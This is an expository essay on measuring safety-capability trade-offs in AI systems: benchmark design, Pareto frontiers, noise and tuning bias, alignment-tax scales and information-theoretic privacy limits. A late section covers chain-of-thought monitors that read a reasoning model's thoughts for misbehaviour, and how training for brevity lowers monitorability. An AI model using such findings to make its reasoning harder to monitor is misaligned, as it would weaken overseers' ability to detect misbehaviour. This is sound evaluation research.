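In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks by hand, and they describe their counts as indicative. They found that 89% use a fixed set of test data, which cannot adapt to a new defence. In 68%, the test consists of isolated exchanges of one question and one answer, so these benchmarks cannot measure what an attacker gains by persisting or by combining answers. The main score is pass or fail in 79%, and only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity. Scores also vary with random seeds, the wording of prompts and the version of the model that judges the answers. Yu and colleagues point out that if a benchmark does not document these sources of randomness, readers cannot easily tell an improvement from noise.

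In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) explain that a fixed test allows repeatable comparisons, while an open-ended search is better at finding new failures but can't show how common those failures are. They recommend using both, together with attacks that the developer has not seen and checks on harmless tasks.

Their survey also lists what a safety test must state before anybody can interpret its score:

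- which behaviour counts as harmful
- what access the attacker has
- how many attempts the attacker gets
- how the judge scores partial answers and refusals
- how much the defence harms legitimate use
- which version of the model was tested, with which settings and tools.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change the measured success rate of an attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence against which 1% of individual attempts succeed may therefore be no safer than one against which attackers have a 60% chance of success over 100 attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on such comparisons of unlike quantities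 or on measurements of low validity.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating failure rates on benchmarks as lower bounds on the risk in actual use, and adding a safety margin. This makes sense for the risk from a determined attacker, but not for the frequency of harm, as figures in the same paper show. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 19% of test requests for sexual content and 15% of those about violence and extremism (the paper's main table swaps these two rates, so the figures here follow its appendix). In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, these subjects made up 5.9% and 0.8% of use. Multiplying the rates gives unsafe answers to about 1.2% and 0.1% of all requests. Both estimates are far below the benchmark failure rates, and they differ by a factor of almost ten although the failure rates are similar. A filter that removes most of the common failures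 could greatly reduce these estimates without changing a determined attacker's chances of success.

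## How is a frontier drawn from few and noisy runs?

Even with a good safety test, each version of a model gives only one operating point, and training another version can take hours or days. The developer also doesn't know in advance which settings are worth trying. DP-SGD, the private training method, has five main settings: the number of passes through the data, the number of examples per update, the learning rate, the limit on each example's influence and the amount of noise. Several combinations can give the same ε but very different accuracy. Trying every combination of four values per setting takes 4⁵ = 1,024 runs, and many will be far from the frontier.

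### Measuring a frontier by its area

To choose the next run, or to compare two methods, researchers need a score for a whole set of points. They usually use hypervolume. Each point dominates the rectangle between itself and a chosen reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. When each point has three scores instead of two, the hypervolume is a volume.

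Suppose method A has two settings, one with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.5, the other with 0.6 and 0.8. Method B has a single setting with 0.8 and 0.7. None of the three points dominates another. Counted from (0, 0), A's rectangles have areas of 0.45 and 0.48 and overlap by 0.30, so A scores 0.63. B scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Other reference points can reverse the order:

| Reference point (safety, capability) | Method A | Method B |
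|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| (0.3, 0.2) | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| (0.57, 0.47) | 0.019 | 0.053 |

Two published rules for placing the reference point rank A and B differently in this example. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places it beyond the frontier's worst score on each axis, by a tenth of the frontier's range. This gives the last row, where B scores almost three times as much as A. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) suggests placing it a full range beyond the worst score when the user prefers extreme points. This gives the second row, where A scores higher.

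The reference point is therefore partly a value judgement. For a safety intervention, the developer could set it at the lowest safety and capability scores that would be acceptable in a released model. A point below either minimum then adds nothing. If the minimums are 0.5 for safety and 0.4 for capability, B is the better method by this measure.

Researchers already rank AI systems by hypervolume. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) compared 15 versions of a program that writes the code around a language model, scoring them on accuracy, safety and the number of tokens used. Their method had a hypervolume of 0.481, against 0.362 for an earlier system that optimised accuracy alone. A different reference point could widen, narrow or reverse that gap.

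### Letting a statistical model choose the next run

Hypervolume can also guide the search for good settings. Avent, González and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Discovery of Privacy–Utility Pareto Fronts*, used it in a method called DPareto, a form of Bayesian optimisation for differentially private algorithms. It works in four steps:

1. Train models at a few random settings. Calculate ε for each setting and measure accuracy on a test set, averaged over several runs.
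2. Fit two statistical models, called Gaussian processes, to the results. One predicts ε at any untried setting and the other predicts accuracy. Each prediction comes with an uncertainty, which is usually larger far from the settings already tried.
3. For each candidate setting, calculate how much hypervolume it would add if the predictions were exactly right. Multiply this by the probability that the current frontier will not dominate the actual result. Run the candidate with the highest product.
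4. Add the result to the data and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the search has found only method A's two points and measures area from (0, 0). One candidate has predicted scores of 0.8 and 0.7, which would add 0.04 to the area. Another has predicted scores of 0.95 and 0.5, which would add 0.025. The first has a 50% chance of improving the frontier and the second a 90% chance. Multiplying each added area by its probability gives 0.020 and 0.0225, so the search tries the second candidate.

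Avent and colleagues tested DPareto on two tasks. One was to predict from demographic records whether a person earned more than $50,000, using simple classifiers. The other was to recognise handwritten digits, using two small neural networks. Each search began with 16 random settings and then chose 256 more. The reference point was an ε of 10 and an error rate of 100%, so the largest possible area was 10. DPareto produced a larger area than random search in nearly every experiment, although the researchers had carefully chosen the distributions for random search to make it perform well. For the income task, they measured the average advantage over 19 random searches of 256 runs each:

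| Classifier and training algorithm | Extra area with DPareto | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, SGD | 0.158 | 0.053 to 0.264 |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 0.439 | 0.272 to 0.607 |
| Support vector machine, SGD | 0.282 | 0.161 to 0.402 |

One extra percentage point of accuracy at every ε up to 10 would add 0.1 to the area, so the advantages are equivalent to 1.6 to 4.4 points of accuracy, averaged over that range. But the intervals reflect only chance variation in the random searches. Avent and colleagues ran DPareto once per classifier and treated it as deterministic, although its random starting points could also affect the result.

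DPareto also beat grids of 243 and 1,024 settings. On the income task, its 256 chosen runs gave about the same frontier as 1,500 random ones. The extra calculations took about 45 seconds, less than 0.01% of the time needed for the digit task, which implies more than five days of training. The main drawback is that the runs must be done one after another, because each choice depends on the earlier results. A developer with many processors can do all the runs of a random search at once and may finish sooner.

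The resulting frontiers also showed that the two neural networks did about equally well when privacy was weak, but the one with two smaller layers did much better when privacy was strong. This difference would not have been visible if the networks had been compared only at one weak privacy setting.

The same search is harder to apply to safety interventions. DPareto calculates ε from the settings and measures only accuracy, while a language model developer has to measure both safety and capability. Most safety scores also measure only how well a model resists the attacks in the test. An automated search would tend to pick settings where the test happens to miss successful attacks, so the developer needs to check those settings with stronger attacks.

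### Lucky points

Picking the best of many noisy results makes the frontier look too good. Suppose a developer tries 16 settings, all with a true score of 70%, and tests each on its own random sample of 100 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The highest of the 16 scores will on average be 1.77 standard errors above the true score, or about 78%.

Settings are more likely to appear on a frontier if luck raised their measured safety or capability. If 16 settings have the same true safety and capability, and the errors in the two measurements are independent, an average of 3.4 settings will appear to form a frontier. Points on a frontier always run from safer and less capable to less safe and more capable, so noise alone can look like a trade-off.

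The overstatement is smaller when the settings really differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of s and the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of e, the model of Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, gives an expected overstatement of

κ · e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is 1.03 for the best of four candidates and 1.77 for the best of 16. In the example above, this comes to 5.7 points if s is as large as e, instead of 8.1 if s is zero.

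Hu and Tang also measured the effect. They had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score was higher than accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about six points.

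Published frontiers can have this bias. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plots each AI agent's best run, with bars for the highest and lowest results, but Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, ran each agent five times on a set of coding problems and plotted the average. Avent and colleagues also drew separate frontiers from the best and worst runs at each setting, and found that the gap between them was widest where privacy was strongest.

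Noise can put a dominated point on the frontier or remove a good one. It can also lead a user to choose the wrong point from a correctly identified frontier. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) shows this with simulated users who have different preferences. As the noise increased, a standard quality score for the observed frontier improved from 12.7 to 7.1 (lower is better), but the true quality of the users' choices got slightly worse, from 13.0 to 13.4.

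Testing one trained model on more questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained models five times with the same data and settings but different random seeds. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Suppose seeds cause a standard deviation of four points and the choice of 440 test questions adds a standard error of two points. A score from one training run then has a standard error of 4.5 points. Using ten times as many questions reduces it only to 4.0, while averaging the scores from five training runs, with the original questions, reduces it to 2.7.

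### Unequal tuning

A method can also look better because its developers spent more effort on its settings. Training a chat model further on harmless instructions often weakens its refusals, and some methods mix in extra safety data to prevent this. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, compared one such method with ordinary training of Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Training | Unsafe answers | Usefulness (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
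|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default settings | 15.96% | 4.46 |
| Extra safety data | 4.81% | 4.30 |
| Ordinary, tuned settings | 4.62% | 4.89 |

Compared with the default settings, the extra data seem to improve safety a lot and reduce usefulness a little. Compared with the tuned settings, they do worse on both measures, though the safety difference is a single answer if the test had 520 questions, as the percentages imply. The result supports ordinary training only if the search for good settings was equally thorough for the method with extra data.

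Tuning lowered the model's score on harmless prompts from a collection of jailbreak attempts from 80.5 to 74.8, a drop that MT-Bench did not detect. The two other models tested also fell, by five and nine points. Part of the gain in safety was therefore a move along the frontier, trading utility for safety.

Unequal tuning can have a much larger effect in other fields. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), a study of models that simulate physical systems, found that it could change the apparent gap between methods by orders of magnitude. Equal tuning budgets help, but they can be too small. According to *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a search may find good settings well before it can rank the methods reliably.

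Researchers also have to decide what counts as an equal budget. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that a training algorithm called Muon outperformed competing algorithms given the same amount of data, but that the ranking at equal training time depended on the model and the implementation. For safety interventions, it is fairer to equalize total computation than the number of points on the frontier, because changing a filter's threshold or using saved copies of a model adds points without extra training.

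### Joining the points

Charts often join neighbouring points with straight lines, which implies that every point on those lines is achievable. Random mixing can make this true. If a service sends each request to one of method A's two versions at random, its average scores lie on the line between the two versions' scores. Sending two thirds of requests to the safer version gives an average safety of 0.8 and an average capability of 0.6. Method B is still better, with a capability of 0.7 at the same safety.

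Kapoor and colleagues use this argument to draw their frontier of accuracy against cost as a convex curve, which leaves out any agent that a mixture of two others beats. This can remove many points. In *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026), a study of cost and quality in AI workflows, only six of the 15 frontier points for one benchmark were on the convex curve. Dropping the other nine reduced the hypervolume by only 0.00066, although one of them was 0.07 away on the rescaled axes. Even a small loss of hypervolume can matter to a user who can't mix systems and might want that point.

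Mixing is much less suitable for safety, because an attacker can try again. Suppose the laxer version always answers a dangerous question and the stricter one never does. If the service tosses a coin for each request, the attacker has a 50% chance of getting an answer on the first attempt, but a 99.9% chance within ten attempts. The risk shown on the line is 50%, but in practice the service is about as unsafe as its laxer version. Assigning each user permanently to one version prevents this only if attackers can't open new accounts.

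Straight lines also require scores that are averages. Randomised response, for example, mixes truthful answers, for which ε is unlimited, with coin flips, for which ε is 0. An equal mix has an ε of 1.1, which is not the average of the two. When mixing is impossible or unsafe, the chart should use steps instead of sloping lines, because steps show only what the measured points achieve. An intermediate setting of the same method may do better or worse than the line, so the developer has to test it.

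### A protocol for safety interventions

These problems suggest the following procedure for comparing two or more interventions:

1. **Fix the measures first.** Before any runs, choose the baseline model, the safety and capability tests, and the lowest acceptable score on each. If the comparison uses hypervolume, these two minimums give the reference point.

2. **Give every method the same budget.** This includes older methods and simple ones. Count all the computation spent on the search, and report which settings were varied, over what ranges and how many times.

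3. **Sweep from light to strict.** Cover the whole useful range of each method, with random search if many runs can go at once and Bayesian optimisation if they have to follow one another.

4. **Freeze a shortlist.** Keep the settings on the apparent frontier and those just behind it, since noise may have pushed a good setting back. After this step, nobody changes the settings.

5. **Retrain and test again.** Train each shortlisted setting with several new seeds and score the results on questions and attacks that played no part in the search. The attacks should include some designed for the particular defence. With a budget of 40 training runs, a developer could spend 25 on the search and 15 on training five shortlisted settings three times each.

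6. **Draw the frontier with its uncertainty.** Use only the new scores. Draw random samples, with replacement, from the seeds and the questions, and recalculate the frontier for each sample. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results forms a band. Use the same sampled questions for every method, so that a hard set of questions affects all of them.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), a study of when reasoning models should stop thinking, calculated confidence bands for its frontier from 10,000 samples. The bands are pointwise, so each point on the frontier has its own 95% interval. With 20 independent points, the chance that all 20 intervals contain the true values is 36%. A claim that one method is better everywhere therefore needs a wider, simultaneous band.

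Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a way to calculate simultaneous bands for tuned language models. They also froze a shortlist of candidates and scored it on separate questions, which in their experiments could change the conclusion about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt. Their proof covers a weighted mixture of the shortlisted candidates, not a single winner, and they treat the search as fixed. The bands therefore don't show how much the result would change if the developer repeated the whole search.

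## How can losses in different units be put on one scale?

Even a carefully estimated frontier uses the units of whichever tests the developer chose. Suppose one safety intervention lowers a model's score on a mathematics test from 92% to 90%. A second lowers its score on a four-option science test from 27% to 25%, and a third changes neither score but adds two seconds to every answer. The model still solves most of the mathematics problems after the first intervention, but after the second it does no better on the science test than random guessing. The two-second delay may hardly bother someone in a chat, but it adds more than half an hour when an agent makes a thousand calls in a row.

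### Relative benchmark loss

The simplest common scale is the share of the original performance that the model lost. If s₀ is the baseline model's score, s₁ the score after the intervention and c the score from random guessing, then

relative loss = (s₀ − s₁) / (s₀ − c).

With c = 0 for the mathematics test and c = 25% for the science test, the losses are 2% and 100%, respectively. Someone who has to find and correct every mistake might prefer to compare error rates. On the mathematics test, the error rate rose from 8% to 10%, which means a quarter more mistakes to correct.

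Relative loss is calculated by dividing by the baseline score, so a tiny change looks very large when that score is close to zero, as happened with factual recall in the OGPSA comparison. Relative loss also covers only the abilities that the developer tested.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Another approach is to compare the two models' outputs directly, without marking any answers. If P(x) is the probability that the baseline model gives output x, and Q(x) is the probability that the altered model does, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

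D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero if the models behave identically and has no upper limit. Differential privacy limits the largest of these log ratios, while KL divergence averages them.

Take a request that the baseline model answers 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. After safety training, it answers 80% of the time. The divergence is

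0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037.

Swapping P and Q gives 0.044, so a report has to state the direction. If the altered model always refused, D(P‖Q) would be infinite but D(Q‖P) would be 2.3.

The formula gives 0.037 whether the request is harmless or dangerous, but more refusals are a loss only when the request is harmless, because the training is meant to make the model refuse dangerous ones. A developer measuring this loss should therefore calculate the divergence on harmless requests only.

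Even then, the divergence can be small when the model has lost a rare skill. Suppose one request in 10,000 is in Icelandic, and the model's accuracy on those requests falls from 99% to 1%. If we count only whether each answer is right, the divergence on those requests is 4.5, but the average over all requests is 0.00045. If the share of answers that start with a greeting also rises from 50% to 60%, that harmless change adds 0.020, about 45 times as much.

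*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) limits changes to a model with the chi-squared divergence, Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x), citing evidence that it is a more robust limit than KL. Chi-squared gives more weight to large changes, but the greeting, at 0.040, still counts about four times as much as the lost Icelandic, at 0.0097.

Despite this weakness, KL divergence can help predict which training runs will damage a model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models on new tasks with many settings. They measured each model's divergence from its baseline on the new task and its losses on older tasks. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in those losses for a small image-recognition network, and 71% for language models learning mathematics, science or tool use. The method doesn't require testing the old abilities, so it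 adds little work during training.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so a straight line explains only about 27% of the variation. It estimated each divergence from 100 examples, and noise may account for some of the weakness. A rising divergence is therefore a reason to test a model's abilities, but those tests are still needed when the divergence is low.

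### Compute-equivalent loss

A third scale expresses the damage as lost training compute. The compute-equivalent loss is the compute used to train the baseline minus the smaller amount that would have given the same performance as the altered model.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, use this scale because equal improvements in a model's prediction error can take very different amounts of computing. Reducing the error from 10 to 9 is much cheaper than reducing it from 3 to 2. To convert one into the other, they trained four ordinary models of different sizes and fitted a curve of the form

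ℓ = α · C^(−β),

where ℓ is the prediction error, C is the computation used in training, and α and β are constants. If an intervention raises the error from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁, the altered model is equivalent to one trained with a fraction (ℓ₀/ℓ₁)^(1/β) of the original computation. With β = 0.05, a 1% rise in error is equivalent to losing 18% of the training budget. With β = 0.1, it is equivalent to losing about 9%.

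Shilov and colleagues wanted a model that knew as little biology as possible. Their method, SGTM, steers what the model learns from biology articles into a small set of weights and deletes those weights after training. They compared it with leaving out the biology articles (the weak filter) and with also leaving out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter). All the models had 254 million parameters and learned from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of the training budget that each method in effect wasted:

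| Subject | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (the knowledge to remove) | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the baseline. These models trained for as long as the baseline did, so they saw more articles on general subjects.

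The separate rows matter because the 5% figure for general knowledge would misrepresent how much a medical student loses under SGTM. The 99% and 95% in the first row are further apart than they look, because the remaining knowledge of biology is worth 1% of the training budget in one case and 5% in the other. The 99% is also the least certain figure. Shilov and colleagues had to extend the curve beyond their measurements to reach it, because the smallest of the four models used to fit the curve had about 2% of the largest one's computation.

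A model that has lost its knowledge of biology but kept its knowledge of history doesn't resemble any model that simply had less training, so the scale matches the two models only on the chosen measure. For refusal training, prediction error would often be a poor measure, and the developer would instead need a curve that relates computation to scores on useful tasks.

### How much of a model does an explanation capture?

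Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model, partly so that people can detect dangerous behaviour. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the activity in one layer as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activity from that description. To test how accurate the reconstruction is, researchers substitute it for the real activity and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

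*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with a reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on a scale earlier researchers had used, where 0% is the model's performance with the activity set to zero and 100% is its normal performance. But with the reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

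Both figures describe the same substitution. Setting the activity to zero damages the model so much that the denominator of the relative score becomes very large. If doing so raised the prediction error from 2 to 12, for example, a substitution with a score of 98.2% would still leave an error of 2.18. With β = 0.05, that error is equivalent to keeping only 18% of the training computation.

The 10% figure measures how much the explanation leaves out. GPT-4's users lose nothing when researchers study the reconstruction, so the figure would be an alignment tax only if a developer ran the reconstructed model in place of the original.

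Developers can also build models that are easier to explain from the start, but these models take more computing. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero, up to 999 in every 1,000. The parts these models needed for a simple task were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. However, the models required 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable capability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that the method still takes substantially more computing than ordinary training.

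### The rate tax

A feature is easiest to interpret if it stands for one concept. Autoencoders often learn features that mix several concepts, because this lets them describe the same activity with fewer features. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) calculate what is lost when mixing is forbidden. They use two terms from data compression. The rate is the average number of active features per input, and the distortion is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

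In their simplified model, each concept is either present or absent and has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Imagine that 50 of every 100 inputs involve both chemistry and danger, 10 involve chemistry alone, and 40 involve neither. An autoencoder with at most two features could use any of these dictionaries:

| Features | Rate | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| "dangerous chemistry" and "chemistry alone" | 0.6 | 0 |
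| "chemistry" and "danger" | 1.1 | 0 |
| "chemistry" only | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "danger" only | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first dictionary is the most efficient, but it has no feature for danger as such. In the other three, each feature stands for one concept. Including a concept adds its frequency to the rate, and leaving it out adds the same amount to the distortion. For such dictionaries,

rate + distortion = average number of concepts per input,

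which is 1.1 here. Matching the perfect reconstruction of the first dictionary therefore takes a rate of 1.1 instead of 0.6. With the rate held at 0.6, the price is a distortion of 0.5.

The rate-tax theorem generalises this example. Suppose that, at rates of at most k, no autoencoder with one concept per feature is as accurate as the best one that mixes concepts. Then a one-concept autoencoder needs a rate of at least N − δ, which is greater than k, to match that accuracy. N is the average number of concepts per input, and δ is the largest distortion among the one-concept autoencoders that are accurate enough. In the example, with k = 1, δ is 0 and the minimum rate is 1.1. The tax arises because chemistry and danger often occur together, which allows a combined feature to lower the rate.

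This formula holds only under the simplified model's assumptions. Mencattini and colleagues also prove, without those assumptions, that a stricter limit on mixing can never reduce the lowest possible rate for a given distortion. This result leaves open whether the rate rises or stays the same.

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a real language model, so researchers can't measure mixing directly. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine substitute measures on published autoencoders for Google's Gemma, and none clearly followed the predicted trade-off. But even a good measure of mixing could fail this test, because the theorem concerns the best possible autoencoder for each limit on rate and distortion, and the individual autoencoders they compared may fall well short of the best.

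The rate tax also has its own unit. Each extra active feature is one more thing for a person or program to read, but it doesn't make the language model less capable. Converting the tax into money or computing would require an estimate of the money or computing needed to read each feature.

### Paying for reasoning that a monitor can read

A second model can monitor a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can predict what the model does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of monitorability and an experiment on what must be given up to get it. Researchers trained a series of models whose pretraining budgets differed by a factor of up to about 100, and gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran each model at several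 levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal capability.

A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A developer who switches to the smaller model can keep the same capability but needs more computing for each answer. OpenAI calls this cost a monitorability tax. It uses the same term for a small loss of capability, which appears when the alternative is to spend the extra computing on longer reasoning by the larger model. These invented figures show both versions:

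| Model | Computing per answer | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Large, brief reasoning | 10 | 60 |
| Small, long reasoning | 15 | 60 |
| Large, longer reasoning | 15 | 63 |

The small model uses 50% more computing than the first row and is three points less capable than the third. Adding these two differences would count the same loss twice.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one noticeably did not fit the pattern of the others, so the size of the tax is uncertain. OpenAI has since published monitorability results for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and plans to include such results in the system cards of future reasoning models.

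Anwar and colleagues studied the trade in the opposite direction. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which saved computing but lowered its monitorability on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. Further training to make the reasoning more informative recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the saving in reasoning length. The percentages put monitorability and reasoning length on one scale, but they don't show how small the change in monitorability was. The 56% amounts to 0.18 points, and the percentage would be the same if the loss and the recovery had both been ten times as large.

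### Choosing a scale for a decision

No single scale suits every decision, because each leaves out something that matters elsewhere:

| Decision | Most useful scale | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model still good enough for a particular job? | relative loss on a test of that job | damage to other abilities |
| Is a training run changing the model too much? | KL divergence on harmless requests | loss of rare skills, and whether a change is good or bad |
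| Should future models use this training method? | compute-equivalent loss for each subject | errors in the fitted curve, and abilities outside the measure |
| Should a slower but safer system replace the current one? | computing per answer at equal capability | waiting time |

Computing is the easiest of these units to convert into money, but the same percentage of training and of use can cost different amounts. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $400 million to run over its lifetime. If a training method wastes 10% of the training budget, making up the loss costs about $11 million, assuming the waste stays at 10% as the budget grows. A monitor that adds 10% to the computing for every answer costs $40 million. If the model cost only $50 million to run, the monitor would cost $5 million, less than the training method.

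Waiting time should be measured separately, because systems that use the same amount of computing can differ greatly in speed. A service can generate several short answers at once and keep the best, but a model has to write a long chain of thought one token at a time. OpenAI's comparison leaves this delay out, so a small model that appears to perform well for the computing it uses may still be too slow for some users.

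## What is the best trade-off that any method could reach?

The comparisons so far have all been between existing methods. Suppose the best known way to make a model safer lowers its capability by ten points. That loss may be unavoidable, or there may be an undiscovered method that lowers it by only one point. Experiments can't rule out a better method, but information theory sometimes can, because it sets limits that hold for every possible method. Privacy researchers have used it to calculate exact frontiers for simple kinds of data, and one group has extended the approach to language models.

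### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of an unknown quantity X measures how uncertain an observer is about it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each possible value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because the result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

Learning something related to X usually reduces the uncertainty. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for somebody who knows Z. The mutual information is the size of the reduction:

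I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

Suppose X is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Z is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. An observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about X and has 0.469 bits left after seeing Z, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. If X is a secret and Z is a published value, privacy researchers call the mutual information the leakage and the remaining uncertainty the equivocation.

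### How much information a given accuracy requires

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, used mutual information to work out how far one can compress data if some errors are acceptable. Let X̂ be an altered version of X. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = the smallest possible I(X;X̂) if the average distortion is at most D.

For a long series of values, R(D) is also the number of bits per value that the best compression method needs. If the values are fair bits and the distortion is the fraction of bits that are wrong, R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D.

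Suppose a file has a million random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 10% of them may be wrong after compression. An obvious method is to store 800,000 bits and guess the other 200,000, since about half of the guesses will be wrong. The formula gives a minimum of 531,000 bits, a third less, and very good compression methods can get close to it. A developer of AI safety measures would like a similar number for the smallest possible loss of usefulness.

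### Adding a secret

*Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Databases* (Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor, 2011) adapts Shannon's theory to databases with both public and private attributes. The attributes are related, so publishing a person's weight may reveal something about their blood pressure. The data holder therefore publishes a distorted version of the public attributes. Utility is higher when there is less distortion, and privacy is measured by equivocation, the uncertainty about the private attributes that remains after publication. Hirosuke Yamamoto had solved the case of one public and one private attribute decades earlier, and the paper extends his result to larger databases and to users who already have related information.

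For each level of distortion D, the frontier gives the greatest equivocation, or remaining uncertainty, that any method can leave. The proof first shows that no method can leave more than a certain amount of uncertainty, then constructs a method that leaves exactly that much. Since this upper limit can be reached at each D, the resulting curve is the true frontier.

The formula is simple if weight and blood pressure follow a normal distribution. Let ρ be the correlation between them, σ² the variance of weight, and D the average squared error in the user's best estimate of a person's weight. The smallest possible leakage is then

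L(D) = ½ · log₂ [1 / (1 − ρ² + ρ²D/σ²)],

and the data holder can achieve it by adding normally distributed noise. With a correlation of 0.8, the frontier looks like this:

| Error in weight, as a share of its variance | Smallest possible leakage about blood pressure (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 75% | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 |

No method that works from the weights alone can do better than these figures. However, the last row assumes that the user knows nothing else about the person. Suppose the user already knows the person's height, which explains 40% of the variance in weight and is related to blood pressure only through weight. The user's error then can't exceed 60%, and the user has 0.21 bits of information about the blood pressure even if the data holder publishes nothing.

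### Who loses under the optimal method

Sankar and colleagues also solve the case of categories, such as names or occupations, where the same attribute is both useful and sensitive. Suppose a file lists four occupations, held by 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of people, and the data holder may publish the wrong occupation for 25% of people. Under the method that leaks least, the published shares are about 62%, 31%, 8% and 0%, so everyone with the rarest occupation appears under another one.

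Sankar and colleagues consider the removal of rare values an advantage, because those values reveal the most about a person. But anyone who studies the rarest occupation can no longer use the file. The method is optimal only for the average error rate, which can hide a small group's loss, as a filter's overall false-alarm rate can.

Disclosing the least information that still gives users the required utility does not always give the most privacy. Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor argued that it does in *Utility and Privacy of Data Sources* (2010), but corrected this in their 2011 paper. Suppose each record holds two independent fair bits, A and B, A is also the secret, and users accept an average error rate of 25% across the two.

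| Method | Total information disclosed | Leakage about A |
|---|---|---|
| Make 25% errors in both bits | 0.38 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Publish B exactly and nothing about A | 1 bit | 0 |

Both methods give users the same average accuracy, since a user who has to guess A is wrong half the time. The second reveals more information in total but none of the secret. By the same reasoning, a safety intervention that removes specific dangerous knowledge is preferable to one that makes every answer vaguer.

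### The privacy funnel

Distortion is a poor measure of utility if users care about how much they learn rather than how closely the published data resemble the original. In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) therefore use mutual information to measure both privacy leakage and utility. If Y is the useful data, X the private data and Z the published version of Y, the privacy funnel problem is to minimize I(X;Z) while keeping I(Y;Z) above a chosen level.

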